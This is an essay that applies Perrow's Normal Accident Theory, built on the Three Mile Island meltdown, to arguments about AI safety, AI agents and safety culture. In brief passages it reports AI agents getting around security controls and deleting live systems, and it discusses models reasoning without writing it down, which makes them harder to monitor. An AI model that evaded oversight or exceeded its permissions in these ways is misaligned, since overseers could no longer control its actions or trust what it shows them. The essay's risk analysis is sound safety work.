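# Three Mile Island and Normal Accident Theory in arguments about AI safety

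## The accident at Three Mile Island and the theory Perrow drew from it

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence often cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, because the sociologist Charles Perrow built on it a theory that certain technologies will sooner or later have serious accidents, however carefully people run them. The plant stood near Middletown, Pennsylvania, and had two reactors. On March 28, 1979, the second of them, Unit 2, lost much of its cooling water and part of its core melted. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* ranks it as the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is the federal agency that licenses reactors.)

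The standard account comes from the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), a twelve-member body that the White House set up two weeks after the accident. Many writers call it the Kemeny Commission after its chair, John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College.

### From a stopped pump to a melted core

A reactor of this type has two loops of water. The primary loop runs through the hot core, under enough pressure to keep the water liquid. The steam generators transfer its heat to a secondary loop, where the water boils and the steam drives a turbine. The primary loop is connected to a tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with steam above it and cushions changes in pressure. The relief valve is at the top of that tank.

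At 36 seconds past 4 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the turbine shut down automatically. With little carrying its heat away, the water in the primary loop grew hotter and expanded, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. But radioactive material left over from fission kept giving off about 6 percent of the heat the reactor had been producing, enough to wreck the fuel if water does not cover it.

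The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The indicator light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Closed valves on the emergency feedwater lines added to the confusion for the first eight minutes. In the first 100 minutes, some 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of the primary loop's capacity, escaped through the relief valve and a drain line that the operators were using to remove what they thought was surplus water.

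About two minutes in, falling pressure started two emergency high-pressure injection pumps, which poured roughly 1,000 gallons a minute into the primary loop. Some two and a half minutes later, the operators shut one pump off and throttled the other, cutting the flow to under 100 gallons a minute. According to the President's Commission, they would have prevented the damage to the core if they had not cut the flow, even with the valve stuck open.

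The operators had a reason for this seemingly absurd step, and it matters for Perrow's later argument. No instrument measured the water level around the core. As the NRC explains, the vessel was always full in normal operation, so its designers had seen no need for one. The operators relied instead on the level in the pressurizer, which normally works because water there implies a full vessel. But with the valve open and the pressure falling, water in the core began to boil, and the steam pushed the remaining water up into the pressurizer. The level there rose while the system as a whole was emptying.

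The operators' training had also taught them to fear a rising water level in the pressurizer. If the pressurizer fills completely, the system "goes solid", which means it loses its cushion of steam, pressure becomes hard to control, and pipes or equipment may break. So when the operators saw the level climbing towards the top while pumps added water at full rate, they cut the pumps. But pressure was low, and the plant's superintendent of technical support, who arrived at 4:45, had never seen a high level and a low pressure together. The Commission thought the falling pressure should have alerted the crew to a leak, but it also found their training greatly deficient and their procedures confusing.

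The temperature in the pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident and the pipe often ran close to 200°F, so the shift supervisor attributed the extra heat to the relief valve opening briefly, as it was supposed to. Over 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators had no way to suppress the trivial ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind.

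Shortly after 5 a.m. the pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators feared the pumps would be damaged and had shut off all four by 5:41. At 6:22 they closed a backup valve, which stopped the leak, but they did not restore full injection for almost another hour, for reasons nobody has explained. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the twelve-foot core was above the water.

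### Damage, radiation and health

The hot metal tubes around the fuel reacted with steam and produced hydrogen, which burned or exploded in the containment building that afternoon and raised the pressure there by 28 pounds per square inch. The President's Commission estimated that the tubes had failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods. It could only cite competing calculations of how much fuel had melted, one of which gave a range from none to a few tons. That range turned out to be too low. Workers did not lift the head off the reactor vessel until 1984, and the American Nuclear Society's *What Happened and What Didn't in the TMI-2 Accident* now reports that more than one-third of the fuel melted.

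Very little of the most worrying material escaped. Between 13 and 17 curies of radioactive iodine reached the environment, while about 7.5 million curies stayed in the primary loop alone. The plant also released between 2.4 million and 13 million curies of noble gases, which are chemically inert. The NRC gives the average dose to the roughly 2 million people in the area as about 1 millirem above background, compared with about 6 millirem for a chest X-ray.

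The President's Commission concluded that doses this small would cause either no cancers or too few to detect. One projection was 0.7 extra cases in total. On every estimate the Commission considered, the number of additional cancer deaths was practically certain to be below ten, in a population where about 325,000 people would die of cancer anyway. The main health effect it found was severe but short-lived mental stress, which was worst among people living within five miles and families with preschool children. The financial damage would be $1 billion to $2 billion even if the reactor could run again, which it never did.

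Whether the plant came close to a catastrophe is harder to settle. The Commission asked what would have happened if one more thing had gone wrong, and calculated that even after a full meltdown, the containment building and the bedrock beneath it would very probably have held back most of the radioactivity. It did not claim certainty, and had not examined, for instance, further operator errors during a meltdown or weak points where pipes and cables passed through the containment walls. It thought the accident had already gone too far to be tolerable, whether or not it was a near miss.

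### Perrow's first version

According to a profile in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Perrow had never thought about industrial accidents until the government's investigators asked him to take part. He wrote a paper for them on the organizational side of the accident, then reached a much bleaker conclusion than theirs. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he argued that nobody could have prevented the accident and that others like it were bound to follow, "even in the best of plants". Whether the record supports him is disputed, partly because engineers had warned of the same sequence of events beforehand.

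According to the article, a normal accident has four features. There are warnings, but people can recognize them only afterwards. Several pieces of equipment or design fail, which is unavoidable because nothing is perfect. Operators make errors, many of which count as errors only once someone has worked out what was happening. The failures combine into something far worse than their sum, so that, in Perrow's arithmetic, minus two plus minus two can equal minus five thousand. He called this "negative synergy".

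On this view, training cannot solve the problem because operators train for accidents that designers have foreseen, usually with a single main cause, while the possible combinations of several failures are nearly limitless. When something new happens, operators fit it to a pattern they know. Perrow explains the injection decision this way, and his account of the operators' reasoning is persuasive. But he understates what they did. He says they cut the flow to "about half", while by the Commission's figures they cut it by more than nine-tenths.

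The 1981 article does not make clear which systems have such accidents. It says that they generally occur where the parts are "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'", as if the two terms meant the same thing, so a reader could not use this description to distinguish a reactor from a dam.

### Two properties instead of one

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued 1999) distinguishes interactive complexity from tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts tend to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see or understand. Tight coupling means that the system has too little slack to keep a disturbance from spreading before anyone can step in.

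The book illustrates complexity with a tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat, and leaked along a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated into an explosive gas and a spark ignited it. The cargo tank affected the engine room only because the two were close together, and no designer had intended any connection between them. Other sources of complexity include parts that serve two subsystems at once, unfamiliar feedback loops, and instruments that give only indirect information, like the pressurizer level at Three Mile Island.

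Perrow contrasts complex interactions with "linear" ones, which are expected or at least plainly visible. Complexity in this sense has little to do with a system's size or sophistication. He thinks linear interactions predominate in every system, so systems differ only in degree. Ohio University's review of *Normal Accidents* suggests that, roughly, perhaps 90 percent of interactions are linear in the vulnerable systems, compared with 99 percent in the others.

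Coupling depends on how much time and how many alternatives a process allows. In a tightly coupled process, steps cannot be delayed or reordered, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little to spare in supplies, equipment or people. Backups have to be in place beforehand because there is little chance to improvise them. The Three Mile Island reactor was extremely tightly coupled, even for a reactor. Perrow noted that its steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, while those in some other designs took 15 or 30.

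Since a system can have either property without the other, there are four combinations:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Post office | University |

A failing dam may be impossible to save, but the people watching it understand what is happening. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but they do little harm because a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision next month. In a post office, most trouble is easy to understand and can wait. The two problems occur together only in the nuclear plant's cell. Operators there need time to work out what is wrong, but the process leaves them none, and this combination is the core of Normal Accident Theory.

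Redesign can move a system to a different cell of Perrow's grid. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* gives the example of air traffic control, which became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes kept aircraft apart. The theory therefore treats accidents as inevitable only while a system has both complex interactions and tight coupling.

### Which accidents count

Perrow does not claim that most accidents are normal accidents, which he also calls system accidents. In a system accident, several failures interact in a way the designers did not anticipate. He distinguishes these from component failure accidents, in which one or more parts fail and the consequences follow in a sequence the designers had anticipated. Both kinds begin with a failure, often a trivial one.

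Few accidents are system accidents. Ohio University reports the book's estimates that American nuclear plants filed about 3,000 reports of safety-related events a year, that a tenth of these events were accidents, and that 5 to 10 percent of the accidents were system accidents. That works out to 15 to 30 system accidents a year across the industry, nearly all of them obscure. Perrow writes that "it is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," and he likewise calls system accidents normal without claiming that they are frequent.

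The category of normal accidents is narrower than popular use of the term suggests. *Accidents, Normal* excludes the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, on the grounds that people made large, avoidable mistakes in all four. Three Mile Island qualifies because, in Perrow's analysis, four failures interacted, each of which the plant could easily have handled alone.

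### Why better management is not enough

Perrow doubted that any organization could meet the demands of a complex, tightly coupled plant, because complexity calls for decentralized authority and tight coupling calls for central control at the same time. When failures interact in unexpected ways, the people closest to the equipment are the ones who can work out what is going on, and they need the freedom to depart from the rules. When a disturbance spreads in seconds, there is no time for local experiment, so operators must follow a prescribed response, and only those at the top can see the state of the whole system. The crew at Three Mile Island followed a standing rule never to let the system go solid, although the rule had not been written for the situation they faced.

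Adding safety equipment does not fully solve the problem, because each device is another part that can fail or interact with others. A precaution started the accident at the Fermi reactor near Detroit, although Perrow classed it as a component failure. A piece of zirconium sheet that safety advisers had insisted on adding came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt.

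Perrow proposed giving up the technology in the worst cases. Besides a system's complexity and coupling, he weighed how many people an accident could kill, including bystanders and future generations, and how much it would cost to do without the system. He was willing to tolerate and improve chemical plants, although they too are complex and tightly coupled. He would have restricted some marine transport and DNA research. He would have abandoned nuclear weapons and nuclear power because he judged the potential for catastrophe very high and the alternatives affordable. A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* found the economic side of this vague and superficial, and Perrow himself described his weighing as "impressionistic". He later softened on nuclear power, telling IEEE Spectrum at 81 that plants could be made safer than he had thought and that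 he had become more afraid of the alternative, global warming.

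## The argument that accidents with AI are unavoidable

Perrow's theory applies to any system with interactive complexity and tight coupling, not just nuclear plants, so it covers AI if AI has both properties. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* (2018), argued that it does. He concluded that many uses of AI may be more prone to such accidents than nuclear power or aviation, and that nobody can design the risk away without giving up many of AI's benefits.

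### Maas's four grounds

Maas starts with the complexity and opacity of AI systems. Opacity here means that it is hard to tell from a system's internals why it behaves as it does. Ordinary software already contains many mistakes, and he cites estimates of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code. Machine learning makes the problem worse because engineers train the system on data instead of writing its rules. They can't look up how it will respond to a new situation, and no simulation covers every situation it will meet. When something goes wrong, the cause might be a faulty sensor, skewed training data, a virus or an input crafted to fool the system, and the operators may have no quick way to tell which.

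Opacity also makes it harder to learn from near-accidents. With some AI systems, nobody knows what one would look like. Maas therefore expects few warning shots, meaning limited accidents that alert people to a larger danger, and thinks we may learn little from a good safety record about how bad the eventual failure will be.

Maas's evidence for tight coupling is mostly speed. Trading algorithms and cyber defenses arguably react faster than anything in a reactor, so a human supervisor can't always step in. Like Perrow, Maas doubts that extra safety devices solve the problem, because automatic shutdowns and monitoring software add parts that can fail unnoticed. They can also make people too trusting. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot air-defense batteries misidentified friendly aircraft and shot them down. Maas cites this case to show how operators who are nominally in control may approve a machine's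 mistaken requests out of habit.

Speed alone doesn't make a system tightly coupled, though. A program can make a thousand bad decisions a second and do little harm if someone can reverse them all the next morning.

Maas's remaining grounds, competing objectives and races between developers, concern the people who build and run AI. A team facing a deadline has a reason not to report a small anomaly, and a company may keep an incident quiet because the details would reveal to competitors how its system works. Developers racing each other may release systems they have barely tested. CSET's *AI Accidents*, a 2021 policy brief from a research center at Georgetown University, also names competitive pressure, alongside speed and complexity, as a factor that makes accidents more likely. These pressures aren't part of Perrow's two conditions, and they wouldn't make a simple, loosely coupled system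 as complex and tightly coupled as a reactor. But they give people reasons to remove slack and to skip the work that might reveal an unexpected interaction.

Maas allows for large exceptions. An algorithm that helps a court decide on a sentence may well be biased, but courts act slowly enough for people to look for errors. In health care and transport, everyone involved wants the system to be safe, which gives even rivals some reason to share what they learn. Maas calls large, cascading errors in AI inevitable in the paper's abstract, but his argument supports only the narrower claim that certain deployments are prone to them, mainly fast ones that people can't interrupt. His remedies fit this narrower claim. He suggests loosening the coupling or reducing the opacity where possible, limiting a system's speed and autonomy outside its intended setting, and using varied AI designs so that they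 don't all fail together.

Perrow's theory probably applies to AI most convincingly in war, where people remove slack on purpose and nobody is in a position to switch off both sides. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, which the think tank CNAS published in 2016, has one chapter on normal accidents and another on normal accidents in competitive environments. A soldier who has to approve each step can hesitate, ask a question or refuse, and an army that automates the decision loses that slack. It has a strong motive to automate anyway, because the faster side has the advantage. Maas takes from Scharre the idea of a "flash war", in which opposing systems react to each other and escalate unexpectedly, much as trading algorithms have caused sudden market crashes.

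### Current and future AI on Perrow's grid

Alan Chan, now a senior research fellow at the AI governance research organization GovAI, also applied the theory to AI in *Loss of Control: "Normal Accidents" and AI Systems* (2021). Chan pointed out that a model may perform badly on data unlike its training data, with unwanted consequences once people use it in the real world. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) built on both Chan and Maas.

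They added two entries to Perrow's grid, "Current AI" and "Future AI Models". They described the AI of the time as highly complex but not tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. Perrow had placed universities in the same cell. They expected AI to move towards the cell containing nuclear plants as algorithms began to interact directly, and concluded that the current approach to building AI would eventually lead to a normal accident. They did not expect fatal risks any time soon.

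Their best example of complexity is machine translation. Older programs worked in separate steps, such as labelling each word's part of speech and then finding its equivalent in the other language, and engineers could check the result of each step before passing it on. A modern neural network does the whole job at once, so although it has fewer stages, engineers have no intermediate results to check for mistakes.

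Bianchi and colleagues then proposed two further properties, which they thought Perrow's grid leaves out:

- **Availability.** Few organizations can build a reactor, but anyone with basic programming skills can download a language model or write an app for a voice assistant. The possible points of failure are therefore spread around the world, and many of the people responsible for them have no training in safety.
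- **Incompleteness.** A power plant is supposed to work, whereas developers release an AI model once it reaches a certain score on a test. The model may then fail on unfamiliar data, on inputs designed to trick it, or on groups of people who are poorly represented in its training data. Bianchi and colleagues ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80 percent of the time.

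Availability increases the number of systems, and incompleteness increases the number of small failures within each one, but neither makes any single system more complex or more tightly coupled. On Perrow's account, system accidents arise when small failures combine, so more small failures should mean more chances for an accident. If the systems are loosely coupled, however, the result may just be many minor failures.

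The essay's central example is a language model connected to a self-driving car so that passengers can talk to the car. Each system is already complex and incomplete. To be useful, the language model has to connect to the steering, brakes and accelerator, so a misunderstood sentence can move the car. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a screen that asks the user to confirm the operation. This loosens the coupling by adding a pause between the model's output and the car's response.

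This is a good example of how a designer can move a system across the grid, but asking for confirmation works only for decisions that can wait, such as a new destination. An emergency stop leaves no time to ask. A passenger who has pressed "yes" two hundred times may well press it again without reading, as Maas's point about habitual approval suggests.

Bianchi and colleagues reject abandoning AI the way Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power, because they think AI is too closely tied to the economy's future. They call for better regulation and more explainable systems. They also treat Chernobyl as confirming Perrow's theory, although *Accidents, Normal* does not count it as a normal accident.

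### The theory as a checklist

If the theory really does identify dangerous systems, engineers should be able to use it before anything goes wrong. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, tried to make this possible. Their method asks the user to list everything that an AI component can affect and to rate the coupling and interactions around each item. A table adapted from Perrow's grid then gives the risk of a system accident:

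| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| **Medium** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low** | Low | Low | Medium |

Other ratings cover whether people could step in, including how long the AI's output takes to have an effect, how visible the system's state is, how often anyone looks at it and how easily an operator could correct a fault. Rules based on these ratings require an extra layer of monitoring if effects follow almost immediately and visibility or attention is poor, unless the effects are trivial. They also require a backup that doesn't use AI if faults are hard to correct and the system can't go offline.

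Williams and Yampolskiy tried the method on a Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner. They rated its movement around the house as a medium system accident risk, with maximum damage of about $200. After they wrote this, a similar robot got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. They acknowledged this was more harm than they had thought possible. The episode is minor, but it shows that a checklist can't fully answer Perrow's argument, because users can rate only the interactions they think of, and the important interaction in a system accident is one that nobody thought of.

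The checklist also has a problem with centralization. Williams and Yampolskiy state that centralizing a system reduces its complexity but tightens its coupling, while decentralizing it does the reverse. Perrow claimed that complexity requires decentralized authority and tight coupling requires central control, so a reactor needs both at once. On Williams and Yampolskiy's view, reorganizing the plant would reduce one danger but increase the other.

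The difference matters because they advise reducing complexity around the AI component and adding centralized control whenever the risk is medium or higher. This is meant to move the system towards the safe corner of the table, where interactions are linear and coupling is loose, but by their own account centralized control would tighten the coupling. The rule also treats a dam, which has tight coupling and linear interactions, the same as a university, which has loose coupling and complex interactions, because both score "medium". Perrow would agree with central control for the dam, but he would expect it to do harm at the university, because it takes discretion away from the people who can see what is going on.

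Williams and Yampolskiy also looked at a public database of 92 AI incidents and found some degree of malicious intent in only eight. This suggests that most reported AI failures are accidents. It doesn't show that they are normal accidents, because a single faulty component can cause an accident too.

### Coupling since 2023

The claim that few systems connect models together is out of date. Companies use AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating other software, and give some of them access to live computer systems. Some agents work with or against each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report that Chan co-wrote, sorts the resulting dangers into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

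*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), by Lorin Hochstein, gives the clearest account of how this could produce a system accident. Hochstein, who writes about failures in large software systems, was responding to a proposal by the entrepreneur Boris Tane. When a company's software breaks at night, an engineer on call normally gets an alert and fixes it. Tane wants agents to respond first and wake a human only when they can't fix the problem. The agents would therefore need permission to change the running system without asking anyone.

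Hochstein expects that the agents will often succeed, but he worries that they will eventually meet a problem that is too hard for them and try to fix it anyway. In that scenario, their attempt makes things worse, they try again, and people step in only after several failed repairs. Those people then have to understand both the original fault, which was already too complicated for the agents, and everything the agents have done to the system since. They may even have to work against agents that are still making changes. At Three Mile Island, too, a well-meant response to a misread situation did most of the damage.

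Hochstein also doubts that better models will make agents easier to predict, because greater capability makes their behavior more complex without making it more human. He cites an incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents got around security controls in ways no reasonable colleague would have.

However, Tane's on-call scenario is a forecast, and he thinks most teams won't adopt the idea. Software also tends to have slack that a reactor lacks. Engineers can often restore a backup, undo a change or switch the agent off, whereas the core at Three Mile Island went on producing heat after the chain reaction had stopped. How tightly an agent is coupled to everything else depends largely on what its owners allow it to do. An August 2026 essay on AIhub, a website about AI research, makes this point about agents that delete a company's live systems, noting that people defined the permissions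 that made the deletion possible and authorized the deployment.

The coupling premise is much stronger than it was in 2023, but it is true only of some deployments. It is true of an agent that can change a live system and delete the backups, but a chatbot that drafts letters for a person to read is still loosely coupled.

### Opacity since 2018

Maas wrote that research on explaining AI decisions was in its infancy. The field has grown a great deal since then, but two leading teams have turned away from their most ambitious goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues reported that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where his team had mainly aimed to understand the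 mechanisms of neural networks completely and now favors work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

One reason for the change, which bears directly on Perrow's argument, is Lindsey's concern that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to check for trouble. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

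Written reasoning is an indirect indicator, much like the pressurizer level that misled the operators at Three Mile Island. The comparison isn't exact, because AI developers know that their indicator is getting worse and are building others. Lindsey's team is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic already runs some of these monitors, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. Williams and Yampolskiy warn that a misleading explanation from any such tool can be worse than none. They cite two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island that gave conflicting information and added to the confusion.

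There is also evidence that networks are less opaque than researchers assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by the LessWrong writer testingthewaters, summarizes work by the company Goodfire on neurons, the small units that make up a network. Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single recognizable role, and automatically written descriptions of them predicted when they would fire. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this holds for their unpublished designs. Even if it does, it addresses only part of Perrow's worry, because the trouble at Three Mile Island came from interactions between valves and pumps that engineers understood individually.

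### The model or the system around it

Bianchi and colleagues support their claim that AI meets Perrow's criteria by noting that the language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This is weak evidence, because Perrow defines complexity by unplanned interactions, not size.

A neural network is arguably complex in this sense too, since no engineer planned how its parameters interact and hardly anyone can follow what they do together. But a normal accident requires several failures that combine, and parameters don't fail the way parts do. They stay fixed after training unless someone changes them. When a model gives a bad answer, usually no parameters are broken. The model is working as its training left it, and its bad answer is the failure of a single component in the larger system. Goodfire's pruning result also suggests that a network can lose much of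 its activity without much harm, which is evidence against tight coupling.

Perrow's theory therefore applies much better to the system around the model, which includes the tools it can use, its permissions, the other software it affects and the people who are supposed to watch it. Maas seems to have this in mind when he describes AI as an "assemblage" of sensors, algorithms and human operators. The model's opacity still matters, because it makes the larger system harder to understand while something is going wrong. But AI in general has no single place on Perrow's grid, since the same model could belong near the university in one company and near the nuclear plant in another.

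The surrounding system can also become more complex while the model stays the same. In *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (2026), John Allspaw applies to AI a pattern that the safety researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker had observed when advanced but opaque technology enters critical work. The technology brings new abilities, which raise everyone's expectations, and new complications, which workers handle with improvised workarounds. The workarounds hide the complications from managers, so the system seems to run smoothly until a situation arises that the workarounds can't handle. People looking back then attribute the failure to human error. Allspaw's examples from software engineering are plausible but hypothetical. If the pattern holds, better tools for looking inside models would not reveal much of the complexity, because it consists of what people do around the models.

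## The argument that safety culture can keep AI accidents from becoming catastrophes

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) accept Perrow's premise that accidents are inevitable but reach a more hopeful conclusion than he did. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, they argue that a well-run organization can make AI accidents much less likely to turn into catastrophes.

### From *Challenger* to AI

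The argument starts with disasters that happened without competitive pressure. The space race had largely died down by the time *Challenger* exploded in 1986, and the Soviet state ran Chernobyl without foreign competition. In April 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that had no significant rivals accidentally released anthrax, killing at least 66 people. So accidents would still happen even if AI developers stopped racing each other.

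Reactors and rockets also rest on well-established theory, and engineers test their parts to extremes. AI has no comparable theory, its industry standards are looser, and its components are less reliable than parts such as gas tanks. If people can't prevent accidents even with technology they understand, they are unlikely to prevent them with AI. Flaws in AI can also stay hidden for a long time. KataGo, a program that beats the best human players at Go, turned out to have a weakness that lets amateurs beat it consistently.

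Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that organizations should both try to eliminate accidents and make sure that accidents don't cascade. Their example of an AI accident is a bug at OpenAI, where researchers were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text by rewarding it for good answers. While tidying the code, the researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards the answers it was supposed to avoid. The model produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight, and nobody stopped it.

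In Perrow's terms this is a component failure, because a single mistake led directly to the expected result. But it fits the argument well enough. The mistake was trivial, nobody was watching, and the result was harmless, presumably because the model was still in training and the public wasn't using it.

The main remedy is safety culture, in which people treat safety as a goal of their work rather than a constraint on it. They can report problems without fear of punishment, and their leaders take the reports seriously. Hendrycks and colleagues also want staff to have a questioning attitude and keep looking for discrepancies in conditions everyone takes for granted. A security mindset goes further by requiring staff to imagine how an attacker could make the system fail, and not to assume it is safe because a short brainstorm found no problems.

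They add layered defenses, which they explain with the "Swiss cheese model". Every safety measure has holes, like a slice of cheese, but several different measures layered together should block most hazards. They also recommend that companies make a positive case for safety before training begins, appoint a chief risk officer, and assign at least 30 percent of their research scientists to safety.

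A fictional story in the paper illustrates why appointing a risk officer isn't enough. A company hires one only to comply with regulation. The officer warns that the next model could help hackers, but the other executives overrule the warning. A hacker then uses the model to attack a bank and fails. The executives take the failure as evidence that their safeguards work, when the attack should have alarmed them. The officer resigns, and terrorists later use a stronger model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

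### How well Three Mile Island fits

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Perrow for the claim that accidents are inevitable in complex systems, but in that discussion they leave out his other condition, tight coupling. This makes the claim too broad, since a university is also complex in Perrow's sense and hardly ever has a catastrophe. Their own advice depends on the omitted condition, because they later recommend "loose coupling" as a design principle so that a malfunction in one part is less likely to bring down the rest.

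Hendrycks and colleagues use a yellow maintenance tag at Three Mile Island as an example of how minor interactions in a complex system can have unintended consequences. They say the tag kept the operators from noticing that a critical valve was closed. Two valves on the emergency feedwater lines were closed when the accident began, and each had a warning light in the control room. The tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other.

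But the President's Commission found that the closed valves "had no significant effect on the outcome of the accident", although they added to the confusion. Hendrycks and colleagues accurately describe the tag as only a contributing factor in the operators' poor grasp of the situation, but the tag is a weak example of a small thing with large consequences. The misleading water level in the pressurizer would have been a better example.

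Perrow also notes that people did not consider the closed valves an important cause of the accident, but they interested him because better training would hardly prevent such mistakes. The plant had one or two thousand valves, and one operator knew of about five that had turned up in the wrong position during Unit 2's short history.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe Three Mile Island as an accident with "few outside influences". This is hard to reconcile with Perrow's account, which repeatedly mentions money. The operators' rule against letting the system go solid had a commercial purpose as well as a technical one, because the reactor would take a long time to restart and the utility would have to buy electricity in the meantime. The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had designed the reactor to keep running when the turbine stopped, which avoided expensive downtime but made the plant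 more dependent on the relief valve. Perrow also presumed that designers were saving money when they fitted indicators that didn't show a valve's actual position.

These are pressures to save money, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues mainly discuss races between rivals. A utility without a competitor can still want to avoid a shutdown. *Challenger* is similar, since Hendrycks and colleagues blame a culture of keeping up the pace of launches. The cases support the claim that disasters happen without competition, but not that they happen without pressure. An AI company that left the race would still be under pressure from investors and bills.

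A bigger problem is the choice of *Challenger* and Chernobyl as examples. *Accidents, Normal* attributes both to avoidable mistakes and does not count them as normal accidents. Such cases are good evidence that organizations matter, but not that accidents are inevitable.

### High-reliability organizations

The evidence that organizations can avoid catastrophe comes largely from research on high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, explains that Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators started this research partly in reaction to Perrow. They studied nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the power grid, and found five habits:

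- These organizations are preoccupied with failure. They study near misses as well as accidents, and they treat a long quiet spell as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.
- They are reluctant to simplify. They employ people with different kinds of training, so that somebody is likely to offer another explanation for a strange reading.
- They pay close attention to operations. A small group always follows the state of the system and checks whether known causes explain its behavior.
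- They practice dealing with surprises, by forming teams at short notice and combining familiar procedures in new ways.
- They don't fix their structure too rigidly. Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and news of a problem travels widely so that it reaches whoever has the right expertise.

These habits might well have helped at Three Mile Island, where the crew found an ordinary explanation for one odd reading after another. A relief valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and an organization preoccupied with failure would presumably have warned every crew with a similar reactor. Perrow was skeptical of such reasoning because utilities sent the NRC thousands of reports a year, and he thought people could pick out the important warnings only in retrospect.

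The fifth habit counters Perrow's claim that no organization can be centralized and decentralized at once. According to Dietterich, high-reliability organizations delegate power to the people operating the equipment but keep management available at all times. That may work when operators have minutes to respond, but it doesn't help much when a disturbance spreads in seconds, unless they have practiced the right response.

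Dietterich wants people and AI systems to form high-reliability organizations. He says the AI should watch for anomalies in its own behavior and pass each problem to a person who can handle it. It should also monitor the human team for complacency or overconfidence, and be able to halt operations. Perrow would probably object that such a monitor is one more part that can fail, and that halting is itself dangerous in some processes.

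Dietterich's advice on where not to use AI is more persuasive. In 15 deployments at public events, face recognition software helped the South Wales Police catch 234 people with outstanding warrants, but it also raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of its alarms were wrong. The police could probably have a person check each alarm. But an officer with a body camera who is facing an armed suspect can't check an alarm, and Dietterich finds it hard to imagine an organization that would make the software safe there. He concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization can't be highly reliable. This is close to Perrow's view that some technologies aren't worth having.

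### Inevitable accidents and avoidable catastrophes

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on both Perrow and the research that arose partly to answer him. This is consistent if accidents and catastrophes are different things. At Three Mile Island, much of the core melted, but the plant contained nearly all of the most worrying radioactive material. Perrow accepted that training and backup systems "help prevent accidents and minimize catastrophe".

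He went on to argue that no such controls can fully manage complexity, so he would expect an accident to happen eventually despite them. The remaining disagreement is about how often this happens.

It is hard to tell from good safety records whether safety culture can keep accidents from becoming catastrophes. If a plant runs for 30 years without a catastrophe, that record rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only a yearly risk above about one in ten. A hundred similar plants with the same record would lower that limit to about one in a thousand. At that rate, the hundred plants would still have a catastrophe every ten years on average.

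It's also unclear how much safety culture contributes to preventing catastrophes. Hendrycks and colleagues cite air traffic control as a hazardous system that organizations run without catastrophes, but the redesign that loosened its coupling may have contributed as much to its good record as the controllers' habits did.

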